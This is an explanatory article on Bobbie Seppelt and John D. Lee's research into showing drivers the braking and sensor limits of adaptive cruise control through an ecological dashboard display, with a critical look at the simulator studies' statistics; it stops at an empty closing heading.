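# Bobbie Seppelt and John D. Lee on showing drivers the limits of adaptive cruise control

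## Why drivers misjudge adaptive cruise control

Bobbie Seppelt and John D. Lee study how people work with automation, especially in cars. Seppelt was Lee's doctoral student at the University of Iowa, where she completed her dissertation, *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback* (2009). Both ask how a car can show its driver what its automation can and cannot do, so that the driver relies on it while it works and takes over before it fails. Their main test case is adaptive cruise control (ACC), which holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car for slower traffic ahead.

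### How ACC works and where it fails

Conventional cruise control holds one speed regardless of traffic. ACC adds a sensor pointed at the road ahead. The system holds the set speed until the sensor detects a slower vehicle, then eases off the throttle, shifts down or brakes until the car is following at a set gap. The gap is measured as time headway (THW), the distance to the vehicle ahead (the lead vehicle) divided by the driver's own speed. Moeckli, Brown and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Cruise Control Interface Requirements*, modelled a Toyota system that offered gaps of 1.24, 2.04 and 3.04 seconds. That system used a laser, and others of its period used radar. Current cars combine a camera with radar, according to James (2026), in *The tech behind your car's adaptive cruise control*. The driver still has to steer and deal with anything the ACC cannot.

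Some of ACC's limits come from a cap on braking. In the simulated car that Seppelt and Lee used, the ACC could apply at most a third of the car's braking power, which slowed it at 0.28 g (g being the acceleration due to gravity). Suppose two cars are travelling at 55 mph with a headway of 1.5 seconds, or about 37 metres, and the one in front brakes to a stop at 0.5 g. It needs about 62 metres to stop, while the car behind, slowing at 0.28 g, needs about 110. Even if the ACC started braking at the same instant and kept braking to a standstill, the car would need about 11 metres more than it had, so the driver would have to brake harder to avoid a collision.

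The sensor also has limits. The Toyota system had a range of 400 feet and a field of view 16 degrees wide, and it could not detect vehicles moving slower than 7 mph, including a car stopped in the lane. On a tight curve, the lead vehicle can leave the radar beam. Moeckli and colleagues note that an ACC that has slowed down behind another car may accelerate back towards the set speed if it loses track of that car. Rain can also weaken the radar signal enough that the system temporarily loses the lead vehicle.

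When the lead vehicle brakes too hard for the ACC, the driver can see the cause. Rain makes a sensor failure more likely, but the driver cannot tell from the rain or the lead vehicle's behaviour when one is happening. In both cases the visible result is a shrinking gap, and people are not good at spotting one early. As Seppelt and Lee explain in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible* (2007), time headway and time to collision (the distance divided by the closing speed) often change so gradually that drivers cannot perceive the first changes. In the example above, the gap shrinks by only about a metre in the first second and by about four metres in the first two. By the time the change is obvious, the driver has lost part of the time available for braking.

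### Reliance and trust

A driver who cannot easily see a failure coming has to depend on what they already believe the system can handle. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe two ways this goes wrong, using terms from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation in conditions that violate its design assumptions, and disuse is rejecting automation that could have done the job. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In their example of disuse, some paper mill operators refused to use automated controllers and lost the benefits. With ACC, misuse might mean leaving the system engaged in heavy stop-and-start traffic, and disuse might mean leaving it off on a clear, dry motorway. Appropriate reliance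 means using ACC where it performs well and taking over where it does not.

Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. Trust is roughly the expectation that the automation will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, since a driver may trust the ACC and still not find it worth the effort of switching on. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) tends to lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) tends to lead to disuse.

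Drivers' trust can match a system's capability on average and still be wrong at a particular moment. Lee and See use the term temporal specificity for how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. This matters for ACC because the same system can be adequate at noon and inadequate two minutes later in a downpour.

Lee and See divide the information a driver could base trust on into purpose, process and performance. Purpose is why the designers built the system and whether the present use falls within their intent. Process is how the system operates, meaning its algorithms and whether they suit the situation. Performance is what it does and has done, including how reliably. For ACC, purpose would include the fact that manufacturers offer it as a convenience, not as protection against crashes, and process would include the cap on how hard it brakes. Ordinary driving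 provides mostly performance information, which makes the system look more capable than it is. An owner can follow traffic smoothly for months without learning about the cap, because nothing has yet required harder braking.

### What drivers believe about ACC

In a 1995 experiment that Seppelt and Lee cite, Nilsson found that drivers approaching a stopped queue of vehicles failed to intervene because they believed the ACC could deal with it. In 1997 Stanton and colleagues made an ACC accelerate unexpectedly during routine driving, and a collision followed 33% of the time. Those collisions are better evidence of how hard it is to recover than of misunderstanding, because knowing how ACC normally behaves would not have led drivers to expect the malfunction.

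Surveys found that the false belief was common among early owners. Moeckli and colleagues summarise two surveys sponsored by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In Llaneras's 2006 survey, 1% of drivers correctly answered that their ACC would not detect a stopped vehicle. In a 2008 survey by Jenness and colleagues, 43% of owners expected the system to work well or perfectly in helping them avoid a stopped vehicle in their lane, and 27% expected the same when they followed a car on a curvy road. About 90% of the owners said they had read at least part of the manual.

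Moeckli and colleagues then put 24 owners of Toyota and Lexus vehicles with ACC into a large moving-base simulator, also for NHTSA. Only two knew that their car's ACC did not detect stopped vehicles. Eighteen thought it would respond. Of these, 17 expected it to begin slowing and then need the driver's help, and one expected it to stop the car by itself. The other four did not know.

Yet most of these drivers switched the ACC off and braked when they met a stopped car. They also responded to 94% of the events that called for evasive action, usually before the system sounded an alert. One of the two who had answered correctly nearly hit the stopped car, after trying to slow down with the ACC and then taking over late. So a wrong answer on a questionnaire is a poor predictor of a crash. This may be because a driver who expects to have to finish the braking is already partly prepared to do it.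 The sample was also small and made up of volunteers with an average age of 57, who knew that researchers were watching.

The effect of experience is less clear. In the 2008 survey, the more experienced owners were more likely to say that ACC would cope with a stopped vehicle. The only two correct answers in the simulator study came from the group with the fewest miles in their cars, although that group also made all of the most serious errors. But the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reported in *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022) that new owners understood ACC better after six months, largely because they had learned more about its limitations. Drivers may learn the limits they run into often, which would reconcile these findings. Moeckli and colleagues suggest that the rarity of some limitations may explain why knowledge and behaviour did not match.

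All of this describes earlier cars, and the specific answer about stopped vehicles may not hold for a new one. But drivers' understanding of ACC is still incomplete. Mason, Reyes and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of and Experiences with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, surveyed 3,466 drivers recruited online. People who had bought their cars new rated their own understanding of ACC higher than people who had bought used ones, but the researchers found no such difference when they measured understanding directly. Both groups had a moderate but incomplete grasp of the system. Most of the buyers who had tried to learn about ACC used the manual or learned by driving with it.

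Some owners do not know that their car has ACC. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) questioned 1,487 American drivers whose cars came with ACC as standard equipment, according to a catalogue of models and trims, and 17.1% said their car lacked it. Drivers who were both right and confident tended to mention having used the system before, an explanation from the dealer, or clear feedback from the car. These self-reported associations fit Seppelt and Lee's thinking, but they do not show that better feedback would correct the mistake.

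The literature review *How Does Adaptive Cruise Control Use Impact Driver Behaviors, Mental Models*, by Aldugom, Izen and colleagues (2025), collects evidence that such knowledge affects safety. Drivers with a more accurate understanding of ACC reacted faster when it failed to detect something, such as a slow-moving motorcycle. Both training and exposure improved that understanding. Trust was generally high, including among drivers who were unaware or unsure of the system's limits, which Lee and See would call overtrust. Reuters' *Misuse of driver-assistance systems biggest risk to road safety, survey finds* (2026) covers a survey, based on expert opinion rather than crash counts, in which transport specialists ranked misuse of these systems and distraction by in-vehicle features ahead of mechanical faults.

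Drivers do adjust to conditions they can see. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) let 29 people switch ACC on and off as they liked in a simulator. Participants used it for a little over half of the time the car was moving in the lightest traffic, but only about 42% in dense traffic with roadworks. They said they avoided ACC where they expected to brake often. Distracting them with mental arithmetic made no significant difference. Unusually, the simulator's brake pedal did nothing while ACC was engaged, which may have made people more cautious than they would be in a real car.

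### The 2005 simulator study

Using ACC less in busy traffic is a sensible rule of thumb. Seppelt and Lee, with their Iowa colleague Monica Lees, had studied a harder task twenty years earlier: whether drivers can follow changes in the system's ability within a few minutes. In their study, *Driver Distraction and Reliance* (2005), 16 drivers aged 25 to 40 each made two 18-minute drives in a fixed-base simulator, one with ACC available and one without. The researchers told them to use ACC only if weather and traffic allowed safe driving at a steady speed. The drivers also had to answer spoken questions about restaurants throughout, as a distraction.

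Each drive contained two three-minute periods of heavy traffic and two of rain. In traffic, the lead vehicle braked harder and harder for 90 seconds, eventually exceeding the 0.28 g that the ACC could match, and then more and more gently. In rain, the sensor failures became longer and more frequent for 90 seconds, and then shorter and less frequent. Because the ACC's competence fell and recovered in each period, the researchers could compare it with the share of time that drivers kept the system engaged.

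Drivers relied on ACC more in traffic than in rain, even when the system was equally competent in both. This is plausibly because the failures unfolded differently. In traffic, ACC at first compensated for the lead vehicle's braking, so headway hardly changed until the system reached its braking limit, and then headway dropped steeply. Drivers disengaged only after competence had declined considerably. In rain, competence declined more gradually, drivers could see and hear the bad weather, and they disengaged more readily.

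Drivers' reliance on the ACC also lagged behind its competence in both conditions, and the lag was larger in rain. At the same level of competence, drivers used the ACC more while it was getting worse than while it was recovering. In Lee and See's terms, this looks like some misuse during the decline and some disuse during the recovery. One would expect such a lag from people who can judge the system only by its recent results.

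The evidence that ACC slowed drivers' reactions is weaker. In traffic, drivers using ACC braked an average of 3.22 seconds after the lead vehicle began to slow, compared with 2.13 seconds in manual driving, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The delay did not make the drives more dangerous. The ACC was already braking, and there were no collisions in traffic while it was engaged, compared with eight in the manual drives. Seppelt and colleagues called this a net safety benefit. The comparison slightly favors ACC, because drivers chose when to engage it and used it for only part of the drive. In rain, where a sensor failure also disabled the automatic braking, collisions did not differ significantly between ACC and manual control.

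A late reaction is therefore tolerable only as long as the ACC can compensate for it, and the driver in this experiment could not directly tell how long that would be. Seppelt and Lee concluded that drivers needed a display showing how well the sensors were performing and what the system's operating limits were. The usual remedy, a warning, appears only once the automation has failed or the driver must act. They instead used ecological interface design, which identifies the constraints governing a task and displays them in a form people can perceive directly.

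## The 2007 display and how it shows the system's limits

Ecological interface design (EID) comes from process control, the running of nuclear power stations and similar plants. Operators cannot see inside the system they control, so they depend on the displays in the control room. Traditional control rooms had a separate indicator for each sensor, and operators had to work out how the readings fitted together. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, compared this to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms while watching 15 meters that give the coordinates of the arms, the laces and the shoe. Someone reading the meters would have plenty of data but would struggle to notice that a lace had snapped.

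Their remedy was to find and display a system's constraints, the relationships that physics or the system's design imposes. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018) explain in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* that the constraints in an industrial plant include the balances of mass and energy. For example, if water flows into a tank faster than it flows out, the level has to rise at a matching rate. A display that shows inflow, outflow and level together would reveal a leak as a mismatch between them, even if the designer had never considered leaks.

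The main argument for using ecological interface design (EID) where designers cannot foresee every situation is that the physical laws on the display still hold during an unfamiliar fault. Alarms and written procedures cover only the faults that somebody listed, so in any other fault operators have to improvise from their understanding of how the system works. The argument depends on whether the designers found the right constraints and whether the sensors are working.

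Vicente and Rasmussen (1992), in *Ecological interface design*, based the method on three levels of control: practised skill, familiar rules, and reasoning from knowledge of the system. An interface should support all three, and should not force people to reason about something they could see. An ACC display should therefore let a driver see the gap closing without doing arithmetic, and should also help a driver work out why the ACC isn't slowing the car enough.

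Seppelt and Lee wrote that nobody had systematically applied and tested EID in driving. It was unclear whether the method would work there. Plant operators often have many minutes to make a decision, but drivers have seconds, so a complex and unfamiliar graphic might do more harm than good.

### Moving the limits instead of displaying them

Engineers could also set the ACC's limits where drivers already expect them. Goodrich and Boer (2003) proposed this in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, drawing on research they did at a Nissan laboratory. Nissan later funded the 2007 display too, and Boer coordinated the project.

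Goodrich and Boer divided speed control into three skills: holding a speed, following at a chosen headway, and braking to avoid a collision. Experienced drivers know when to switch from following to braking. If the ACC only holds speed and follows, it reaches its limit at about the moment the driver would have braked anyway. If it also does part of the emergency braking, it reaches its limit at a point the driver has never had to recognise. Drivers may then lose time waiting to see whether the automation can handle the situation.

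Goodrich and Boer tested whether drivers have such a switching point by putting people in a simulator with conventional cruise control engaged and having another car cut in front of them. A boundary based on time headway and time to collision correctly separated braking from non-braking in over 85% of the samples. A test-track experiment with professional drivers produced one false alarm and no missed detections. This is good evidence that the boundary exists. The evidence that matching an ACC to it makes takeovers easier is weaker, because neither experiment compared ACC systems with different limits. Goodrich and Boer based that claim partly on Nilsson's 1995 study, in which most drivers using an ACC with limited braking waited for a warning before they intervened.

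The boundary also varies between people. Goodrich and Boer's test drivers settled at significantly different headways, and Seppelt and Lee objected that engineers would have to tune the ACC to each driver. In *Human Factors in Automation Design*, Lee and Seppelt add that drivers' ideas about a system often contain mistakes, and an ACC designed to match those ideas could repeat the mistakes. Even an ACC that matched an accurate idea might perform worse than one with a more sophisticated algorithm. They suggest that better feedback can ease this trade-off by helping drivers understand a system that does not behave as they would.

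Goodrich and Boer expected a perfect match to be hard to achieve, and suggested a "surrogate", such as a well-designed warning, to mark limits that drivers could not sense for themselves. Seppelt and Lee's display fits that description. They modelled their simulated ACC on the Distronic system in a 2004 Mercedes-Benz E-Class. The simulated system's 0.28 g of braking included some that Goodrich and Boer would have left to the driver.

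### How the shape works

The display was a single yellow shape that moved and changed continuously on a 7-inch dashboard screen. The screen sat about 8 degrees to the side of the driver's line of sight and 11 degrees below it. Three variables controlled the shape, all derived from the distance between the cars and the speed of each car.

| Variable | Formula | Effect on the shape |
| --- | --- | --- |
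| Time headway (THW) | distance ÷ own speed | Vertical position: the shape sinks as headway shrinks, and leaves the display above 7 seconds |
| Inverse time to collision (1/TTC) | (own speed − lead vehicle's speed) ÷ distance | Height: the shape fills the height of the display at the point of collision, and stays at a fixed minimum when TTC is over 20 seconds |
| Range rate | own speed − lead vehicle's speed | Width: the shape widens as the closing speed rises |

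Calculating time to collision (TTC) would require dividing by zero when the speeds are equal. Its inverse is zero at equal speeds and rises as a collision gets nearer, so a taller shape means less time. Range rate is positive here when the gap is closing, although the term more literally means the rate at which the distance grows.

When the driver's car is closing on the lead vehicle, the shape is a triangle pointing downwards, like a yield sign. As the two speeds converge, the top edge shrinks to a set minimum width, so the shape never collapses into a line. The triangle remains while the speeds are equal because Seppelt and Lee wanted drivers to stay ready even during steady following, when the lead vehicle could still brake at any time. If the lead vehicle pulls away, the top edge stays fixed and the bottom point widens into a second edge, turning the triangle into a trapezoid. Seppelt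 and Lee intended the trapezoid to look unthreatening and clearly different from the triangle.

In display design, an emergent feature is a pattern that several variables produce together. Lee and Seppelt's simplest example is parallelism, which requires two lines. In the ACC display, the choice between triangle and trapezoid depends only on whether range rate is negative. But the pattern that signals danger involves all three variables, as the triangle widens, stretches and sinks at the same time. This resembles the way a car's image grows as a driver approaches it, and the driver can see it without reading three separate gauges.

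Research on a related display for lane changes provides some evidence that people can read such a shape quickly. The display used the same three variables to show a vehicle approaching from behind. In *Application of ecological interface design to driver support systems*, Lee, Hoffman and colleagues showed people a picture of a car's side mirror with one of four displays on it and asked whether a lane change would be safe. In one experiment, 32 participants had between a quarter of a second and two seconds to look. The yield-sign shape produced the most accurate judgments at every viewing time. A plain bar, which combined headway and inverse TTC into one length, did particularly badly at short viewing times.

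The results were less favourable to EID in general. With two other displays the researchers designed by the same method, accuracy fell as viewing time increased. When a separate group of 24 people always had two seconds to look, the bar matched or beat all three EID displays and required the least effort. However, people using the bar were no more confident when they judged unsafe gaps correctly than when they misjudged them. With the yield-sign shape, confidence and accuracy were moderately correlated for unsafe gaps (0.44). Nobody in either experiment was driving, so the experiments tested how readable the shape is, not whether a driver can spare the attention to look at it.

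### The dashed lines

A moving shape shows what is happening between the cars, but not whether the ACC can handle it, so Seppelt and Lee added dashed lines that stayed in place while the shape moved. A line near the bottom marked a headway of about 1.5 seconds, which was both the gap the ACC maintained and the following distance they treated as safe in manual driving. Two slanted lines marked the braking limit. If the shape grew past them, either vertically or horizontally, the ACC had reached its maximum braking of 0.28 g. With the ACC off, crossing the same lines meant a collision was imminent.

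The lines provide some of what Lee and See call process information, since they show that the system has a limit and how near that limit is. How fast the shape approaches the lines also indicates how soon the driver may have to act. If the lead vehicle brakes when headway is already under 1.5 seconds, the shape changes faster and reaches the limit sooner.

As an illustration, take a car travelling at 25 m/s (about 56 mph) with a gap of 37.5 metres. Its headway is 37.5 ÷ 25 = 1.5 seconds, so the shape sits at the lower dashed line. If the lead vehicle holds a constant speed, the driver's car has to lose the whole closing speed before it uses up the gap. The steady braking needed to just avoid contact is:

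closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 5 m/s, TTC is 7.5 seconds and the car needs to brake at 0.33 m/s², or about 0.03 g, which the ACC can do easily. At a closing speed of 15 m/s, TTC is 2.5 seconds and the car needs to brake at 3 m/s², or about 0.31 g, which is more than the ACC's 0.28 g. Headway is the same in both cases, so a display of headway alone would not distinguish them.

TTC alone would not be enough either. A car closing at 5 m/s from 12.5 metres away also has a TTC of 2.5 seconds, but it needs to brake at only about 0.1 g. On the display, the shape would be as tall as in the 15 m/s case but narrower, and it would sit lower because the headway is shorter.

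The formula can also be written as half of range rate multiplied by inverse TTC, the two variables that set the triangle's width and height. A triangle's area is half its width times its height, so if the display scaled both in direct proportion to these variables, ignoring the minimum sizes, the area would be proportional to the braking needed. Going from 5 to 15 m/s in the example would make the triangle three times as wide and three times as tall, and the braking needed would rise ninefold. This suggests why the shape might work, but it is not how Seppelt and Lee set their dashed lines. By this formula, many combinations of width and height correspond to 0.28 g, so fixed straight lines could only approximate the limit.

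The example also leaves out the event that matters most in traffic, a lead vehicle that is still braking. The display can make a developing problem easier to see, but it responds to hard braking only after the braking has created a difference in speed, because none of its three variables includes the lead vehicle's deceleration. In the earlier example of a car stopping at 0.5 g, the following car, braking at 0.28 g from the start, would be closing at only about 2 m/s after one second. TTC would be about 17 seconds, so the triangle would have barely begun to grow taller. A driver who looked then would have to judge the danger from how fast the shape was changing.

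### Showing sensor trouble

The display needed different cues for rain because a sensor failure is unrelated to the lead vehicle's behaviour. Seppelt and Lee used colour to show how far drivers could rely on the displayed information. As the rain grew heavier, the shape faded from bright yellow to light yellow and then to light grey. The fading meant that a sensor failure was more likely, not that one had occurred.

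When the radar lost the lead vehicle, the shape froze until the radar recovered, then jumped to its correct position. Freezing the shape accurately reflected the loss of radar data, but it was risky for the driver. With no vehicle detected, the simulated ACC accelerated towards its set speed of 55 mph, so the real gap could be shrinking while the display still showed the old one. The freeze was also easy to miss because the shape hardly moved during steady following. The jump was the clearest sign of the failure, but it came only after the failure had ended.

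Seppelt and Lee concluded after their experiment that the fading colour had masked the freezing, which was the only direct sign of a failure. In their chapter, Lee and Seppelt also recommend position or size rather than colour for showing amounts, because colour is ambiguous about whether something has increased or decreased. A driver has no obvious way to tell how much less reliable a pale yellow triangle is than a bright one. Seppelt and Lee suggested lowering the resolution of the image instead, so that the shape would become less distinct as the information became less certain.

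## The 2007 driving simulator experiment

Seppelt and Lee tested the display on 24 drivers aged 25 to 40 in a fixed-base simulator. Twelve drove with the display and twelve without it. Each person made four 20-minute drives, two in rain and two in heavy traffic. In each condition, they drove once under manual control and once with ACC available, which they could switch on and off as they liked.

Every drive contained two three-minute periods and one six-minute period of rain or heavy traffic, with two calm minutes between periods. As in the 2005 study, conditions worsened until halfway through each period and then improved in the same steps. Rain again caused sensor failures, and in traffic the lead vehicle again braked too hard for the ACC. An ACC drive could include up to 44 of these failures, at four levels of severity, but failures occurred only while the ACC was on.

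| Severity | Failures per ACC drive | Length of sensor failure (rain) | Length of braking-limit failure (traffic) | Headway afterwards if the driver did nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16 | 0.5 s | 1 s | 1.5 s |
| 2 | 16 | 1.8 s | 2 s | 1.3 s |
| 3 | 8 | 3.35 s | 3 s | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 4 | 5.27 s | 5 s | 0.9 s |

Drivers could barely notice the mildest failures. In the most severe failures in traffic, the lead vehicle braked at 0.75 g for one second and lost about 16 mph. A car braking at the ACC's limit of 0.28 g takes about 2.7 seconds to lose that much speed. If the driver did nothing, the time to collision at the end of such a failure would have been about 3.5 seconds.

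Seppelt and Lee told all the drivers to keep a headway of 1.5 seconds, which the ACC also maintained, and paid them up to $5 extra for doing so accurately. They also told the drivers how hard the ACC could brake. They told the display group that the shape showed speed and distance, and pointed out the triangle, the trapezoid and the dashed lines, but did not explain what the lines meant or which variables moved the shape. Any benefit from the display therefore came without much teaching, but it is hard to know whether drivers read the lines as the ACC's limits or just watched the shape move.

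Drivers also answered spoken questions about restaurants, as in the 2005 study. This time the secondary task measured how much attention they had left over from driving.

### Braking in traffic

The display's clearest benefit was in traffic. Drivers without it took longer to brake as the failures became more severe, while drivers with it braked sooner and had similar reaction times at every level of severity (p = 0.017 for the difference in pattern). Drivers with the display also braked at a headway of about 1.5 seconds regardless of severity, while the other group let the gap shrink further before braking (p < 0.001). Both reaction time and headway at braking varied less with the display.

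Drivers with the display had no collisions, compared with five for the group without it (p = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. The p-value matches a chi-squared test of five against zero, assuming that each collision was equally likely to occur in either group, but that test is unreliable with so few events. An exact calculation gives a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, that all five would fall in the same group by chance. This calculation also assumes that the collisions were independent, and Seppelt and Lee do not report how many drivers had them. Seppelt and colleagues studied drivers without a display in 2005 and found no such collisions. Those drivers spent half as long in heavy traffic, but the comparison suggests that collision counts in small groups can vary a lot.

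The display group also braked in response to more failures at every level of severity (p < 0.0001). Seppelt and Lee call this a safety benefit. It probably was for the severe failures, but the mildest ones left headway at about 1.5 seconds even if the driver did nothing. If appropriate reliance means leaving the ACC on when it can handle the situation, some of the extra braking was unnecessary.

Some of these tests also appear to treat repeated responses by the same driver as if they came from different drivers. Seppelt and Lee do not discuss this; it is inferred from the statistics they report. Their comparison of headway at braking has 45 degrees of freedom, a number that reflects how many independent observations the test assumes, but only 24 people took part. The equivalent comparison for the secondary task has 22 degrees of freedom. Several responses from one cautious driver give less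 information about drivers in general than the same number of responses from several drivers, so the p-values for braking are probably too small. The difference in headway was large enough that it might remain significant in a stricter analysis, but the borderline results might not.

### Why the display did not help in rain

The display did not significantly affect how quickly drivers braked after a sensor failure, or their headway when they braked. Drivers braked in response to these failures only 46 times, so the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The number was low because drivers tended to switch the ACC off in rain, and the failures occurred only when it was on.

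Seppelt and Lee also blame the display, because its fading colour hid the frozen shape. The features that made hard braking easy to see were of little use in these failures, which were unrelated to the lead vehicle's behaviour.

The weather may have mattered more than either of these. At the peak of each rainy period, drivers could see only 10 metres ahead, which was less than the gap they were supposed to keep. They had a good reason to switch the ACC off whatever the display showed, and a paler triangle probably added little to what they could already see through the windscreen. Seppelt and Lee's breakdown of interventions supports this. Two groups of early takeovers happened mostly in rain, and drivers with the display made 22 of these, compared with 21 for drivers without it.

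### Slow return to the ACC

Drivers in both groups used the ACC less during more severe failures. At the same level of severity, they also used it less in the second half of each period, when conditions were improving, than in the first half, when conditions were getting worse. The difference was large in both rain and traffic (p < 0.0001 for each). The 2005 study had found the same lag, called hysteresis, in which the response depends on the direction of change as well as on the current conditions.

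Lee and See give two reasons to expect this. Trust has inertia, so a failure still affects it for some time after the system recovers. Also, people who have switched automation off often cannot see that it is working again, so they have little reason to switch it back on.

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, turned these ideas into a mathematical model. A person's preference for automation is their trust in it minus their confidence in their own manual control. At each step, the model updates that preference:

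new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × (believed capability of the automation − believed capability of manual control) + random variation

The smaller s is, the longer old impressions last. People switch the automation on only when their preference rises above a threshold, and off only when it falls below the negative of that threshold. Between the two, they leave it as it is. Gao and Lee used a threshold of 0.27 for one set of data. With that value, someone whose preference was 0.1 would leave the automation on if it was already on, and leave it off if it was off.

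The beliefs in the formula also depend on information. Gao and Lee simulated one kind of automation that operators could observe at all times, and another that they could observe only while using it. The simulated operators relied on both equally until the automation recovered from its faults, then returned sooner to the kind they could always observe. ACC is closer to the second kind, because a driver who is braking manually does not see how the ACC would have handled the same situation.

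Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment in which 24 people ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant. Trust and reliance adjusted faster when people heard a continuous sound linked to the state of the plant than when they heard unrelated noise. The model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in reliance, although Gao and Lee had chosen some of its parameters to fit those data. The difference between the two kinds of automation came only from simulation.

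If the model is right, a display that keeps running while the ACC is off should shorten the lag. Seppelt and Lee's display kept running, but they report no such effect. Outside the failures, drivers used the ACC about two-thirds of the time, and the two groups did not differ significantly in this either. The display may have changed how drivers responded to a failure without changing when they thought the system was worth using.

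The experiment cannot show how much of the lag was a mistake. Recovery always came second, so drivers reached it after the worst failures of that period. They could not know that conditions would keep improving, so waiting a minute or two before switching the ACC back on could have been reasonable caution.

### How drivers took over

Seppelt and Lee then looked at 163 occasions on which drivers took over from the ACC by braking or pressing the "Off" button. They used k-means clustering, which sorts cases into a chosen number of groups, making the cases within each group as similar as possible. They sorted the interventions into eight clusters using headway, TTC, the speeds of both vehicles, how far the driver pressed the brake, and the car's acceleration. They named each cluster after the situation in which most of its interventions had occurred.

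| Cluster | Average TTC | Average headway | With display | Without display |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Rain: proactive and discomfort | 20.0 s | 1.90 s | 5 | 5 |
| 2. Rain: cautious and early | 19.8 s | 1.94 s | 17 | 16 |
| 3. Traffic: cautious and uncertain of the ACC | 19.8 s | 1.39 s | 7 | 4 |
| 4. Traffic: proactive | 9.4 s | 1.33 s | 9 | 2 |
| 5. Rain: maximum failures | 5.4 s | 0.79 s | 4 | 5 |
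| 6. Traffic: maximum failures | 4.6 s | 1.14 s | 17 | 14 |
| 7. Rain: hazards | 1.5 s | 1.14 s | 10 | 13 |
| 8. Traffic: hazards | 1.4 s | 0.79 s | 18 | 17 |

They classed the first four clusters as safe and the other four as unsafe. The display had no significant effect on how interventions were distributed across the eight clusters (p = 0.610) or on the balance of safe and unsafe interventions (p = 0.172). Safe interventions made up 44% of the total with the display and 36% without it, and each group made 49 unsafe ones. If the display helped, it did so by adding some early takeovers rather than by reducing late ones.

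The claim that the display made drivers more proactive is based on the fourth cluster. This cluster contains 11 interventions in which drivers took over before the lead vehicle's hardest braking, and drivers with the display made nine of them (p = 0.035). Like the p-value for collisions, this one matches a chi-squared test against an even split, and an exact test gives about 0.07. The cluster is also one of eight in an analysis that found no overall effect. Testing all eight separately would give about a one in three chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if the display did nothing. A few drivers could also have made most of the nine interventions.

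How drivers took over provides some further support. Seppelt and Lee argue that pressing the button is a deliberate decision to stop using the ACC, while braking can be a forced reaction. In the two safe traffic clusters, drivers with the display used the button for 10 of their 16 interventions, while drivers without it braked all six times. This fits the idea that the display gave people time to choose, but six interventions are very few to compare against. Within the proactive cluster, drivers with the display still braked five times out of nine.

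These counts are also hard to reconcile with the earlier finding about braking. The clusters include 49 interventions in traffic with the display and 40 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but the difference in braking responses was highly significant. The two analyses must have counted responses differently, and Seppelt and Lee do not explain how.

I would therefore put more weight on the braking results than on the clusters.

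### Attention and manual driving

Drivers with the continuous display answered the restaurant questions faster on average than drivers without it, which is some evidence against the common objection that such displays distract drivers. In rain, the averages were 2.86 seconds with the display and 4.06 seconds without it (p = 0.033). In traffic, they were 3.22 and 4.54 seconds, a difference that narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Both groups answered about 71% of the questions correctly, so the display group was not trading accuracy for speed. Seppelt and Lee concluded that the display had made driving less demanding.

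That is plausible, but different people drove with and without the display, and one group of twelve may have answered questions faster than the other anyway. Seppelt and Lee also chose a spoken task so that it would not compete with looking at the screen. The task can show that the display did not add much mental work, but not how long drivers took their eyes off the road, which is the more obvious danger of a moving shape on the dashboard.

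The display also ran during manual driving, where it made drivers' headway when they braked more consistent in rain (p = 0.019) and traffic (p = 0.035). It did not make them brake sooner, and in rain they braked slightly later with it, though this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052) and their headway was not significantly shorter.

Seppelt and Lee acknowledge that telling people to keep a 1.5-second headway may have made them unusually alert to changes in it. They think this is unlikely to have favoured the display, since both groups had the same instruction. But only one group had a screen with a line at about 1.5 seconds. Even without an explanation, a driver could have worked out what the line meant by watching where the shape sat while the ACC was following normally. The steadier headway therefore partly results from giving people a gauge for the task they were paid to do.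 It is less clear that the display would help someone just trying to follow at a comfortable distance.

### Frequent failures and the missing comparison

A driver who kept the ACC on throughout would have met a failure about every 16 seconds during the rain and heavy traffic. This rate would be unacceptable in a real car. Seppelt and Lee recognised that so many failures may have made drivers more sensitive to them, but they needed enough to study in a short drive.

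Seppelt and Lee argue that the experiment may even have underestimated the display's value. People who have used reliable automation for a long time tend to stop watching it closely, so a driver who rarely saw a failure would need more help. There is good evidence for the first part of this argument. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures of highly reliable automation, as did experienced pilots when faults were infrequent.

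But the same drivers might also stop looking at the display. In the simulator, the lead vehicle changed speed every 9 to 15 seconds in heavy traffic, so drivers constantly had a reason to check the shape. They would have much less reason to check it after months of uneventful driving, and a silent display only helps drivers who look at it. Rare failures could therefore make the display either more or less useful, and an experiment with frequent failures can't show which.

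Seppelt and Lee compared their display with no display at all. They left out the icons used in production cars because those mostly showed fixed settings, such as the chosen speed and gap, which would not have changed during the drives. This comparison is a reasonable way to find out whether the display helps, but it cannot show whether the ecological design was responsible for the benefits. A plain headway gauge might have produced some of them too.

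The paper's abstract ends with the suggestion that "Informing drivers may be more effective than warning drivers", but the experiment did not test this because neither group received warnings. A well-timed warning might also have shortened reaction times and prevented collisions. Seppelt and Lee later compared informing drivers with warning them in *Keeping the driver in the loop* (2019).

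## Continuous feedback compared with warnings

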